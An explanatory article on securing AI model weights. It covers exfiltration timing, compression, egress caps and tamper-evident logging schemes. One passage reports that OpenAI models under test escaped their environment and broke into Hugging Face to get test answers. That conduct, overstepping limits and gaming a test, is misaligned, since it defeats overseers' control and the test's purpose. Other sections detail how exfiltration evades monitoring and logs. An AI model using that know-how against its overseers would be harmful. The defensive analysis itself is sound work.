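# Tamper-Evident Logs and Incident Response for Suspected Theft of AI Models

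## Background: model weights, logs and incident response

A tamper-evident log is a record of events on a computer system that lets a later reader detect whether anyone has altered or deleted entries. Incident response is the organised work of finding, stopping and repairing a security breach. AI developers need both when they suspect that someone is stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. They have to work out what happened from records the thief may have edited, often while the copying is still going on.

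### Weights and where the copies are

During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in small steps until the model's output improves. The weights are stored in ordinary but very large files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. In a long study of weight security, the US research organisation RAND (2024) also put the most capable models of the day in the terabyte range. Nearly all the expense lies in producing the files, so a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

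One model exists as many copies. The training cluster holds the weights while they are still changing, and the training software periodically saves a snapshot, or checkpoint, to separate storage so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Inference servers, the machines that produce the model's answers to users, need the weights in working memory, and a popular model runs on many of them. Backups hold further copies. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected that habit to fade. RAND's list of places to protect also includes the premises of other organisations that run their own copy of the model.

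Encryption gives model weights only limited protection. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that weights must be decrypted and deployed to be useful, and that researchers must put weights on research machines to train new models. The files are therefore unencrypted much of the time, on systems that many people can reach. RAND urged developers to gather all copies on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

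An owner can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but a developer has no equivalent way to recall or disable stolen weights. The file runs on any suitable hardware without contacting the developer, and the thief can duplicate it at will. The US government once warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", as quoted in Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. "Instantaneously" is an exaggeration, since terabytes take time to cross any network, and that delay gives a defender most of the available time to respond. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

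The developer also loses control over how people use the model. Something similar happens with open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights on purpose. Users can strip out the safety constraints and run these models on their own hardware, out of the maker's sight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Thiergart says that anyone holding stolen weights can likewise undo the safety training the developer added before release.

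### What counts as weight theft

Weight theft, or weight exfiltration, is moving a model's weight files out of the developer's protected systems without permission. News coverage often uses "theft" or "leak" for several other things, which call for different evidence and a different response.

Distillation causes the most confusion. It means training a model to imitate another model's answers, and AI companies do it routinely with their own models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, through proxies and shared premium accounts. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its use on this scale, against the providers' terms,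 to extract restricted capabilities. According to Anthropic figures reported by Just Security, three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Distillation of this kind needs only the model's answers, so the weights never leave the developer's servers.

RAND uses a broader definition. It counts distillation among its 38 ways of attacking model weights, and its subject is "theft, copying, or mimicry". That makes sense for someone planning defences, because a good enough imitation also gives an attacker much of the model's capability. The narrower definition works better for someone responding to an alarm. Distillation leaves traces in customer accounts, which the provider can close. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use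 without idle periods among the warning signs. Weight theft leaves traces in storage and network records, and closing a customer's account doesn't help once the file has been taken.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a separate offence. In April 2026 a small group in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located. The article describes people using the model and does not mention anyone copying its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the outside vendor's systems. A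 cruder version of the same offence is called LLMjacking. Attackers find AI servers left open to the internet, or steal the access keys to paid accounts, and run their own work at the victim's expense. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a decoy server, set up by the security firm Symantec, that received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most were probes for exposed models, trials of stolen keys or searches for configuration files. An owner can end this sort of abuse by revoking access.

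Theft of code and know-how is as irreversible as theft of weights and considerably harder to detect. Weights are one large digital object, and their size gives defenders something to measure in outgoing traffic. Know-how is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads, and traffic monitoring will not catch what is passed on in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on.

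Finally, an intruder may change weights without taking them, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) classes this as an attack on integrity (the data are no longer what they should be) and theft as an attack on confidentiality (the wrong people have the data). An intruder with enough access to do one may well be able to do the other.

### Who might steal weights

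Criminals want something to sell, or a capable model without restrictions. Insiders are people with legitimate access who misuse it, or whose accounts someone else is using. The best-documented insider case in the AI industry involved trade secrets, and the official account does not mention model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, between about May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than two thousand pages on Google's AI chips and data-centre software and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account.

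States are the most capable thieves of AI models, and their attacks are the least visible. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known cases will understate the danger by an unknown amount.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are the newest potential threat. In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, which ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* summarises, the models were trying to get the answers to the test. The incident is good evidence that agents can get past barriers meant to hold them, but not that any agent has stolen weights. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that developers should treat the models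 inside a data centre as a new type of insider, and the incident makes that look like a reasonable precaution.

RAND ranks attackers by their resources and defines five security levels (SLs) to match. A system at each level should probably withstand the following:

- SL1: amateurs, and attacks sprayed at random across the internet.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
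- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Developers do not publish which level they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. This is one informed person's guess, and it is more than a year old. If it was about right, most laboratories then had no dependable defence against their own staff, because RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats.

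### Logs, and why intruders alter them

A log is a list of entries that software writes as things happen. An entry on a storage server might read:

`2026-10-14 03:12:07 | account: jlee | host: ckpt-04 | READ | model-x/part-0417 | 4.8 GB | allowed`

A log line gives the time, the account, the machine, the action, the file, the amount of data and the outcome. A single line is weak evidence of theft, but four hundred in one night from an account whose owner is on holiday are much stronger evidence.

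A thief can copy model weights without altering the original, as SecurityWeek pointed out, and the owner may never notice. Logs therefore matter more for weights than for most stolen goods. The log may be the only trace of the theft, which gives an intruder a strong reason to tamper with it. The simplest method is to delete the incriminating lines. A more careful intruder edits them, changing 4.8 gigabytes to 4.8 megabytes or replacing one account name with another so that suspicion falls on a colleague. An intruder can also switch logging off for an hour, leaving a gap that looks like a fault. On an ordinary computer, anyone with administrator rights can do all of this because the log is just another file.

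A tamper-proof log prevents alteration, usually by relying on special hardware or on separate storage that an intruder cannot reach. A tamper-evident log allows alteration but makes it detectable afterwards, much as a broken seal on a medicine bottle shows that somebody opened it. Tamper-evident logs are cheaper, but an investigator who detects a change may not be able to tell what a missing entry contained. Neither design guarantees that entries are true, because an intruder who already controls the machine can make it write a false entry, which the log will then store like any other.

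Writers on AI security often ask for tamper-proof logging, a stronger property than tamper evidence, without explaining how to achieve it. Banerjee and Aarne list "tamper-proof logging" as a needed control. RAND calls for an access log from SL1 upwards, but for hardware protection of the monitoring logs only at SL4. That order is a little odd, because RAND's scheme first covers insiders at SL3, and an insider may administer the logs.

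### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Tamper-evident logs rest on three cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common standard, "hello" gives a 64-character fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing a single letter gives a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. An auditor who recorded the fingerprint of yesterday's log can compute it again today to check whether that log has changed. The auditor must keep the recorded fingerprint where an intruder can't alter it, because a hash involves no secret, and an intruder who edits an entry can compute a new fingerprint and replace the old one.

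A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. Suppose a storage server and a log collector share a key K. For each entry m, the server computes a short tag, t = MAC(K, m), and sends both m and t. If someone without K changes "4.8 GB" to "4.8 MB" on the way, the collector computes the tag for the altered entry, gets a different value and rejects the entry. A guessed 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of being valid. But an intruder who takes over the server can read K from its memory and produce valid tags for any entry, including false versions of old ones.

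A digital signature uses two keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make them. Suppose a developer signs the fingerprint of its log every midnight and sends the signed fingerprint to an outside auditor. The auditor can verify the signature with the public key but could not have forged it, so if the developer later produces a different log for that night, the auditor can prove the discrepancy to a court or regulator. A MAC would not settle such a dispute, because both parties hold the same key and either could have computed the tag.

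### The steps of a response

Security teams commonly divide a response into steps. For stolen weights, the six main steps are detection, triage, decision, containment, investigation and recovery. Detection happens when an alarm goes off or an employee notices something odd. In triage, an analyst judges whether the alarm is real and how serious the theft would be. Someone with the authority then decides whether to act at once or watch for longer. Containment stops the theft from going further, for example by cutting egress, which is all data leaving the network. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused runs of its frontier models in its research clusters where those runs could execute code. Investigation establishes what left, how and through whose account, and recovery returns clean machines and fresh credentials to service. Containment has to happen before the last part of the weight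 file leaves, because recovery can restore a service but cannot make the weights secret again. The steps overlap, because the person who decides needs some of the investigator's findings first, and they sometimes conflict, because a hasty shutdown can wipe evidence that existed only in a machine's memory.

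## How long a theft takes and how long defenders have

Whether containment comes in time depends on how two durations compare. Theft time is the size of the weights, after any compression by the thief, divided by the rate at which data can leave:

`theft time = size of weights × compression ratio ÷ exit rate`

The compression ratio is the fraction of the original size that remains, so a ratio of 0.1 means a file shrunk to a tenth. Response time is a sum of four steps:

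`response time = detection + triage + decision + containment`

Theft time and response time both start when the first byte leaves. Dividing response time by theft time gives the share of the file that has left when the developer cuts the connection. If the result is 1 or more, the thief has the whole file.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's weights fill 1 terabyte (TB) and leave at a steady 1,000 gigabytes (GB) a day, starting at ten in the evening. Nobody notices until six the next morning. Triage then takes an hour, deciding to cut the network connection takes another hour, and cutting it takes thirty minutes. By then, 10.5 of the 24 hours the thief needs have passed, and the thief has 44% of the weights.

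| Situation | Theft time | Share lost in 10.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB at 1,000 GB a day | 24 hours | 44% |
| Same rate, weights compressed to a tenth | 2.4 hours | all |
| Exit rate cut 200-fold | 200 days | 0.2% |
| Exit rate cut 200-fold, weights compressed to a tenth | 20 days | 2% |

The step lengths are illustrative. The model size, the traffic and the 200-fold cut come from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which achieves the cut by re-running a sample of the model's answers to check for hidden data. The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb" a day. Gb normally means gigabits, but at eight gigabits to the gigabyte, the theft would take eight days. The paper's figure is about one day, so the table uses gigabytes.

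The last two rows are too favorable to the defender because they keep detection at eight hours. A theft that runs two hundred times slower is also much harder to see in the traffic. If the thief stays below the level that sets off an alarm, the 10.5-hour response time doesn't apply, and the thief can copy the whole model uninterrupted in 200 days, or in 20 if they can compress it to a tenth of its size.

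### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three regimes according to what people can do about them.

A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, so only limits that are already in place can help. In one example, an attacker controls 10,000 servers and has each one send a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, each server sends 100 megabytes, which takes less than a second over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. An alarm that monitors each server separately might not fire, because 100 megabytes is a small amount of data.

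An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for an incident-response team to reduce the loss. In the worked example, stopping the theft an hour sooner keeps another 4% of the file from being taken.

If a theft takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having by the end, depending on what the thief wants it for. Someone who plans to sell access to the best model available may find a year-old one nearly worthless. But a model that gives real help with building a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out, so the slowness of a theft limits commercial harm more reliably than it limits the security risk.

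Rinberg and colleagues argue that a thief under surveillance must either move fast and face the consequences of detection or keep the rate too low for the defender to see. Monitoring is therefore useful even if it never catches anyone, provided that the undetectable rate is low enough. But the boundaries between the regimes depend on how well the thief can compress the model. In the last row of the table, compression shortens a theft that the defender had stretched to 200 days to under three weeks.

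### How far a thief can compress weights

Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, often to a half or a quarter of full size, and the compressed model has to run quickly and work immediately. A thief can compress the weights so heavily that the model is damaged, then repair it later on other machines. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller this could make the stolen weights in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

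The compression method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short shared table. It then compresses the remaining error the same way, for one to four rounds. The thief sends out the table and the list of matches, rebuilds approximate weights from them, and trains the rebuilt model a little more to restore its quality.

The table shows MMLU scores for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%. Full-precision weights take 16 bits each. AQLM is a leading compression method designed for ordinary use.

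| Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU with the theft method | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 24.1% |

Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, the stolen model loses 1.6 points, while the same model does no better than guessing when compressed with AQLM. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Repairing the compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, so the model's ability came from the compressed weights and not from the repair.

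The evidence for larger models is weaker. With Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at a 7-fold reduction and to 48.5% at about 11-fold. AQLM did almost as well at 7-fold. The comparison with the smaller model isn't quite fair, because the larger one got only a twentieth of the repair training, but these results still don't justify assuming that 14-fold compression barely lowers the score at every model size.

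Brown and colleagues also suggest that bigger models may compress further, perhaps 160-fold for Llama-3-70B. They based that figure on how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals and did not fully test the rebuilt model. Its quality is therefore unknown, and the "100×" in their abstract should count as a conjecture. A developer may also have partly compressed the weights already. If it stores them at 4 bits each, going down to 1.15 bits shrinks the file by a factor of 3.5 instead of 14. A tenth is a sensible figure for planning, but no public experiment has established it for a frontier model.

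### What compression does to theft time

Brown and colleagues apply their results to a thief who controls the inference servers and has to hide the weights in answers to customers. The thief runs fake accounts to collect those answers. In their formula the exit rate becomes the data sent to each user per day, times the number of accounts the thief controls, times the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume at most 200,000 accounts and at most a tenth of each answer, and a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB. Taking both at the maximum, and their assumed 32-fold compression, the formula gives these times:

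| What the model sends its users | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The second row corresponds to the reduction from "months to days" in the paper's abstract. However, 32-fold compression is more than Brown and colleagues achieved in any of their Qwen results, and they call it extreme. The type of output matters even more than compression. Half an hour of video per user per day contains nearly forty thousand times as much data as ten pages of text, and a thief can hide stolen data in all of it.

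The paper then assumes that the defender has a fixed 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, so a text-only theft lasting 188 days succeeds 83% of the time. At 5% a day, that theft almost never succeeds, but the 3.7-day theft still does 83% of the time. The daily chance is a guess, and the model does not let it rise with the thief's activity. This is a real weakness, because somebody operating 200,000 accounts at full capacity is surely easier to spot than somebody operating 200. Compressing the weights also takes computing work on the hijacked servers, which the defender might notice.

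Brown and colleagues tried three defences, and only one of them clearly worked:

- Extra training to make the weights harder to compress raised the cost of compression by 3–10%. Applied to theft time, that turns 2.4 hours into 2.6 at best.
- Periodically transforming the weights, without changing what the model does, is supposed to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times. The researchers found a standard piece of matrix algebra that undoes much of the disguise, and cheaply recovered useful weights from a single layer. Recovering a whole model this way looked much harder, so the defence may still cost a thief something.
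- A forensic watermark hides a short code in the weights that records when and where the copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the code survived further training intact. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

The watermark does not slow the theft, but it could save investigators a good deal of work if a copy turns up later, by showing which data centre the copy came from and when.

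### Caps on outgoing data

A developer can set an egress cap, a hard limit on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, even though it can't control how well a thief compresses the weights. Ryan Greenblatt argued for one in Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are so large that a cap might block them and still let ordinary answers through, even if the intruder had complete control of the inference servers. Most other secrets are too small to protect this way, because a cap that let a company's email work would also let an intruder take its source code.

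A cap is also simple to enforce, because the defender only has to count the bytes crossing a few cables, without recognising what the data is. Greenblatt proposed putting several independent counters on each cable and using cables that physically cannot carry data faster than a set rate.

The argument depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime compared with its own size. Greenblatt expected the two to be within a few orders of magnitude of each other for a developer's best model, since a company planning to spend vastly more on running a model than on training it would do better to train a stronger one. He gave the example of a future 100 TB model that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If the developer could compress this text to 0.1 bits per token, it would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

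That result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token. Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token in small experiments, but Greenblatt considers 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books take up 100 TB, the same as the model. Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, gave about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply rule out theft over the network and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. The second claim has held up better so far, since at least one large developer now uses caps.

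Anthropic announced its controls on 22 May 2025, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's report on the new safeguards lists "egress bandwidth controls" alongside measures such as two-person authorisation. The announcement, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, gives almost the same reasoning as Greenblatt, that the size of the weights helps the defender. Anthropic expected to reach a point where "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker deep inside its systems, but did not claim to have reached it yet.

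The later accounts make more modest claims. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes caps as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It doesn't give the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. According to the report, Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. The August report still lists the caps among ten controls, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which.

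### When a cap buys little time

A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so the most time it can guarantee defenders is the size of the weights divided by that traffic. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) made a very rough guess that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 TB, which gives one day. A commenter on the same LessWrong forum post suggested 1–10 TB a day for each data centre and 1–10 TB for the model, which gives between 2.4 hours and ten days.

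The same division shows why small models are hard to protect. Rinberg gives the example of a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts a public model to a particular job. If the file is 100 MB and the office that uses it sends out 1 GB a day, a cap set at that level guarantees only that stealing it takes at least 2.4 hours. Cheap, popular models are also hard to protect, because developers train them to produce huge amounts of text at low cost. Greenblatt conceded that his scheme would protect them less well or at greater expense. A reply in the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes comparable outflow and model size as a core assumption of the method. When outflow is much larger than the model, a cap high enough to serve customers does little to slow a thief.

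One day is the worst case, in which the thief uses the entire cap and displaces every customer. Another commenter asked Rinberg whether someone would notice if all requests to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and he agreed that they would. A thief who wants to avoid notice can use only the spare capacity. If customers fill 80% of a 1 TB daily cap, the thief can take the remaining 200 GB each day and have the whole model in five days. The more room a developer leaves for busy periods, the less time the theft takes.

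Defenders can use compression too. Greenblatt also proposed keeping a weaker model on both sides of the barrier and sending only the information needed to correct its predictions. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much this compresses the data in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Rinberg estimates that exact compression of ordinary chat would lengthen the theft from one day to about five, or to ten if the weaker model has been trained on the relevant subject. For maths and coding answers, the estimate is about twenty days if the strong model is asked to restate its answer briefly.

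Their most extreme method sends out only ten yes-or-no answers from the strong model, which a weak model outside uses to fix its own attempt. This would stretch the day to 250 days if it always worked, but it let the weak model solve only 23–72% of the problems that had required a stronger model on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones. On several of the easier tests, the weak model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so little of the knowledge was coming from the strong model. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for use.

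The thief's compression and the defender's compression offset each other. If a thief can shrink the weights 14-fold, ten days of protection becomes about 17 hours. That is still much longer than 1.7 hours, and it may be enough for a team that works overnight. A cap does not stop someone who carries a disk out of the building or uses the model where it is.

### Shortening the response

Slowing a theft helps only if somebody notices it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key they should not have had. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had access for several weeks, with Mythos Preview exposed for roughly two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, so this was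 a different kind of incident from a model theft, and one case can't establish what is typical. Still, more than 99% of the model's exposure came before Anthropic knew about it, so halving the 90-minute response would have barely reduced the total.

Alarms on file access and network traffic shorten detection, so they are probably the best place to start. Delegating authority in advance to the person on duty shortens the decision, which can otherwise be delayed until an executive is available. A written plan with tested switches shortens triage and containment, and drills can show which steps are slow. Notifying outside bodies shortens none of the four steps, and it can delay the decision if staff feel they must do it first.

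Trustworthy logs mainly shorten triage. An analyst who sees a suspicious read can act on it immediately if the log is sound, but otherwise must first work out whether the intruder forged that entry or deleted others. The 200-fold slowdown also depends on trustworthy logs, because Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 scheme assumes a tamper-evident record of every input and output, even though the attacker may control the machine that produces the outputs.

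## Hash chains and one-way keys: protecting entries on a captured machine

An ordinary MAC stops protecting a log once an intruder can read the key from the server's memory. A log has forward integrity if an intruder who takes over the machine cannot undetectably change entries written before the takeover. Logging systems usually achieve this by replacing the key after every entry and destroying the old one.

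The cryptographers Bellare and Yee first defined the property for logs, according to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. Many later systems build on a scheme from Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). Schneier and Kelsey had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which contact a bank's computer only occasionally and must protect their own records in between.

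### How the scheme protects an entry

A machine that someone might take over writes the log, and a trusted machine elsewhere checks it later. Before the log opens, the two machines share a secret key, A_1. For each entry j, the logging machine then does the following, where H is a hash function and W_j is the entry's type, such as "file read":

1. It derives an encryption key, `K_j = H("Encryption Key", W_j, A_j)`, and encrypts the entry with it.
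2. It computes a chain value, `Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, encrypted entry, W_j)`. Each chain value depends on the one before, and so on every entry so far. The chain starts from twenty bytes of zeros.
3. It computes a tag, `Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)`.
4. It writes the type, the encrypted entry, Y_j and Z_j to the log.
5. It computes the next key, `A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j)`, and overwrites A_j and K_j.

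Forward integrity comes from step 5. A hash function runs in only one direction, so someone who finds A_4 in the machine's memory can compute A_5 and A_6 but not A_3. The trusted machine kept A_1, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. It can also give an auditor K_j to read a single entry. The auditor cannot forge that entry, because A_j can't be computed from K_j.

All of this assumes that overwriting a key destroys it. A stray copy of A_2 in a memory dump would let an intruder forge entry 2 and everything after it.

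### Four entries and a takeover

Suppose an intruder is using a colleague's account on a server that holds checkpoints. The server writes three true entries, the intruder gains administrator rights, and the server then writes a fourth entry on the intruder's orders:

```
1  03:05  jlee    logged in to ckpt-04
2  03:07  jlee    read model-x/part-0417, 4.8 GB
3  03:09  jlee    started an unknown program
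   -----  the intruder takes over; memory holds A_4  -----
4  03:12  system  backup finished, no errors
```

| What the intruder tries | What it takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read entries 1 to 3 | K_1, K_2 and K_3 | Fails, because the server destroyed these keys |
| Change 4.8 GB to 4.8 MB in entry 2 | New tags under A_2 and A_3 | The old tags no longer match |
| Remove entry 2 and move entry 3 up | A new tag under A_2 | The tag in second place is wrong |
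| Invent entry 4 | A_4 | Works, with a valid tag |
| Cut off entries 2 and 3 and write nothing more | No key | Leaves a short log with a valid tag |
| Delete the whole log | No key | The trusted machine knows that a log existed |

The last row depends on how the log starts. The logging machine sends its starting key to the trusted machine and records the reply. Without that exchange, an intruder could delete the whole file and claim that the log had never started.

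Schneier and Kelsey write in one sentence of the paper that the intruder can't create future entries either. That can't be right for entry 4, since creating it requires only A_4, and they write elsewhere that a captured machine will log whatever the attacker wants.

The second row holds only if someone checks every tag. Computing the chain values requires no secret, so the intruder can alter entry 2, recompute Y_2 and Y_3, leave the old tags in place and add entry 4 with a correct tag over the new chain. An auditor who recomputes the chain and checks every tag will detect the change, but one who checks only the last tag will accept the altered log. Schneier and Kelsey recommended checking only the last tag because they reasoned that a correct tag on one chain value authenticates all the entries before it. Ma and Tsudik pointed out that it doesn't when the intruder holds the latest key. Encrypting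 the entries limits the damage, because an entry altered without its key will usually decrypt to gibberish.

### What forward integrity leaves out

Entries written after the takeover are worthless as evidence, even though their tags are valid. In a theft of model weights, those entries could be most of the log. If the intruder takes over at 03:09 and spends the next 24 hours copying, the server's log is reliable evidence of how the intruder got in, but not of what data left the server. Evidence of the copying has to come from machines the intruder doesn't control, such as those that count traffic on the outgoing network cables. If the thief is an insider who administers the server, the whole log is worthless as evidence, because the insider has in effect taken over before the first entry.

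An intruder can also delete entries from before the takeover. Software cannot prevent this, but it can reveal the deletion if the machine eventually contacts the trusted one. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that preventing deletion requires hardware whose records cannot be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

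Investigators who detect a deletion still lack the deleted entries. Mishra and Sekar note in *Sealing the Window* that without a record of what the attacker touched, analysts must assume that the attacker compromised everything on the machine. On a server that holds weights, they must therefore assume the weights were stolen. Mishra and Sekar see deterrence as the main benefit of tamper detection. An intruder may prefer to leave incriminating entries in a long log, where someone might overlook them, because an auditor who runs the check will certainly find a deletion. That reasoning seems weaker for a thief who needs only one more day to finish copying and doesn't mind what the victim learns afterwards.

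### Cutting off the newest entries

Removing entries from the end of a log is called truncation. Intruders want to delete these entries most because the newest ones describe the break-in. In the example, deleting entries 2 and 3 leaves entry 1 with a chain value and tag that still match. Ma and Tsudik showed that the Schneier–Kelsey scheme is vulnerable to truncation because no single tag covers the whole file and the trusted machine has no record of how many entries there should be.

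The shortened log can never grow again, because the next entry after entry 1 needs a tag under A_2 and the intruder has only A_4. If a storage server normally writes thousands of entries a minute, somebody should quickly notice that it has stopped, but long gaps are normal on a quiet machine. To make gaps noticeable there too, the machine could write an entry every second whether or not anything happened, but Ma and Tsudik object that fixed-rate logging wastes capacity because real events come in bursts.

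Several measures with less overhead also help detect truncation. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing record when it finishes a log. A finished log without one is suspect, but this check doesn't help with a log still in use. They also suggest that machines record one another's chain values. If a second server had stored Y_3, an intruder on the first could no longer pass off a one-entry log as complete. Hoang, Wu and Yuan mention in *Faster Yet Safer* that an auditor can also ask the machine to log a known message just before the audit. An intruder who has truncated the log can't produce a valid tag for that message.

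Ma and Tsudik propose an aggregate tag, a single running value that covers the whole log. The machine makes a tag t_j for each new entry under a fresh key, folds it into the running value with `T_j = H(T_{j-1}, t_j)`, and erases both t_j and T_{j-1}. After the third entry, only T_3 remains. An intruder trying to present entry 1 as the complete log needs T_1, which the machine has overwritten, and recomputing it requires A_1. Ma and Tsudik also describe a version with signatures, so that auditors don't depend on a trusted server. An aggregate also takes less space than the Schneier–Kelsey scheme, whose overhead they put at a minimum of 512 bits per entry, or 64 gigabytes for a billion entries.

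The drawback is that an aggregate can only verify all the entries together. If one character in a billion entries has changed, the check fails without showing where, and an auditor who wants to check one entry has to process the whole log. Keeping the individual tags as well would help, but anyone can combine them, so an intruder could compute a valid aggregate for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik extended their scheme to prevent that, though this made the cryptography more complicated.

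### The tamper window

An entry has no protection until the machine has tagged it and destroyed the key. Schneier and Kelsey admit in a footnote that an intruder who takes control just before the key changes can alter the latest entry, but on a real computer more than one entry is at risk.

Programs make system calls to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. The kernel creates a log entry for every call and puts it in a queue. A separate logging program collects the entries a little later, and older secure loggers added their tags only at that point. The tamper window is the time between an event and the moment its log entry is protected. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, in *Logging to the Danger Zone* (2020), put it at 25 to 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gains administrator rights within that time can remove the untagged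 entries about the break-in. Every later check succeeds, because the protected log never contained those entries.

A quarter of a second can be long enough for a break-in. Mishra and Sekar studied the available exploits for three recent Linux vulnerabilities and found that all of them gained administrator rights within 15 milliseconds. In most loggers, the window grows when the machine is busy. In eAudit, a fast logger from Sekar's laboratory, it shrank under load but could reach several seconds on a nearly idle machine.

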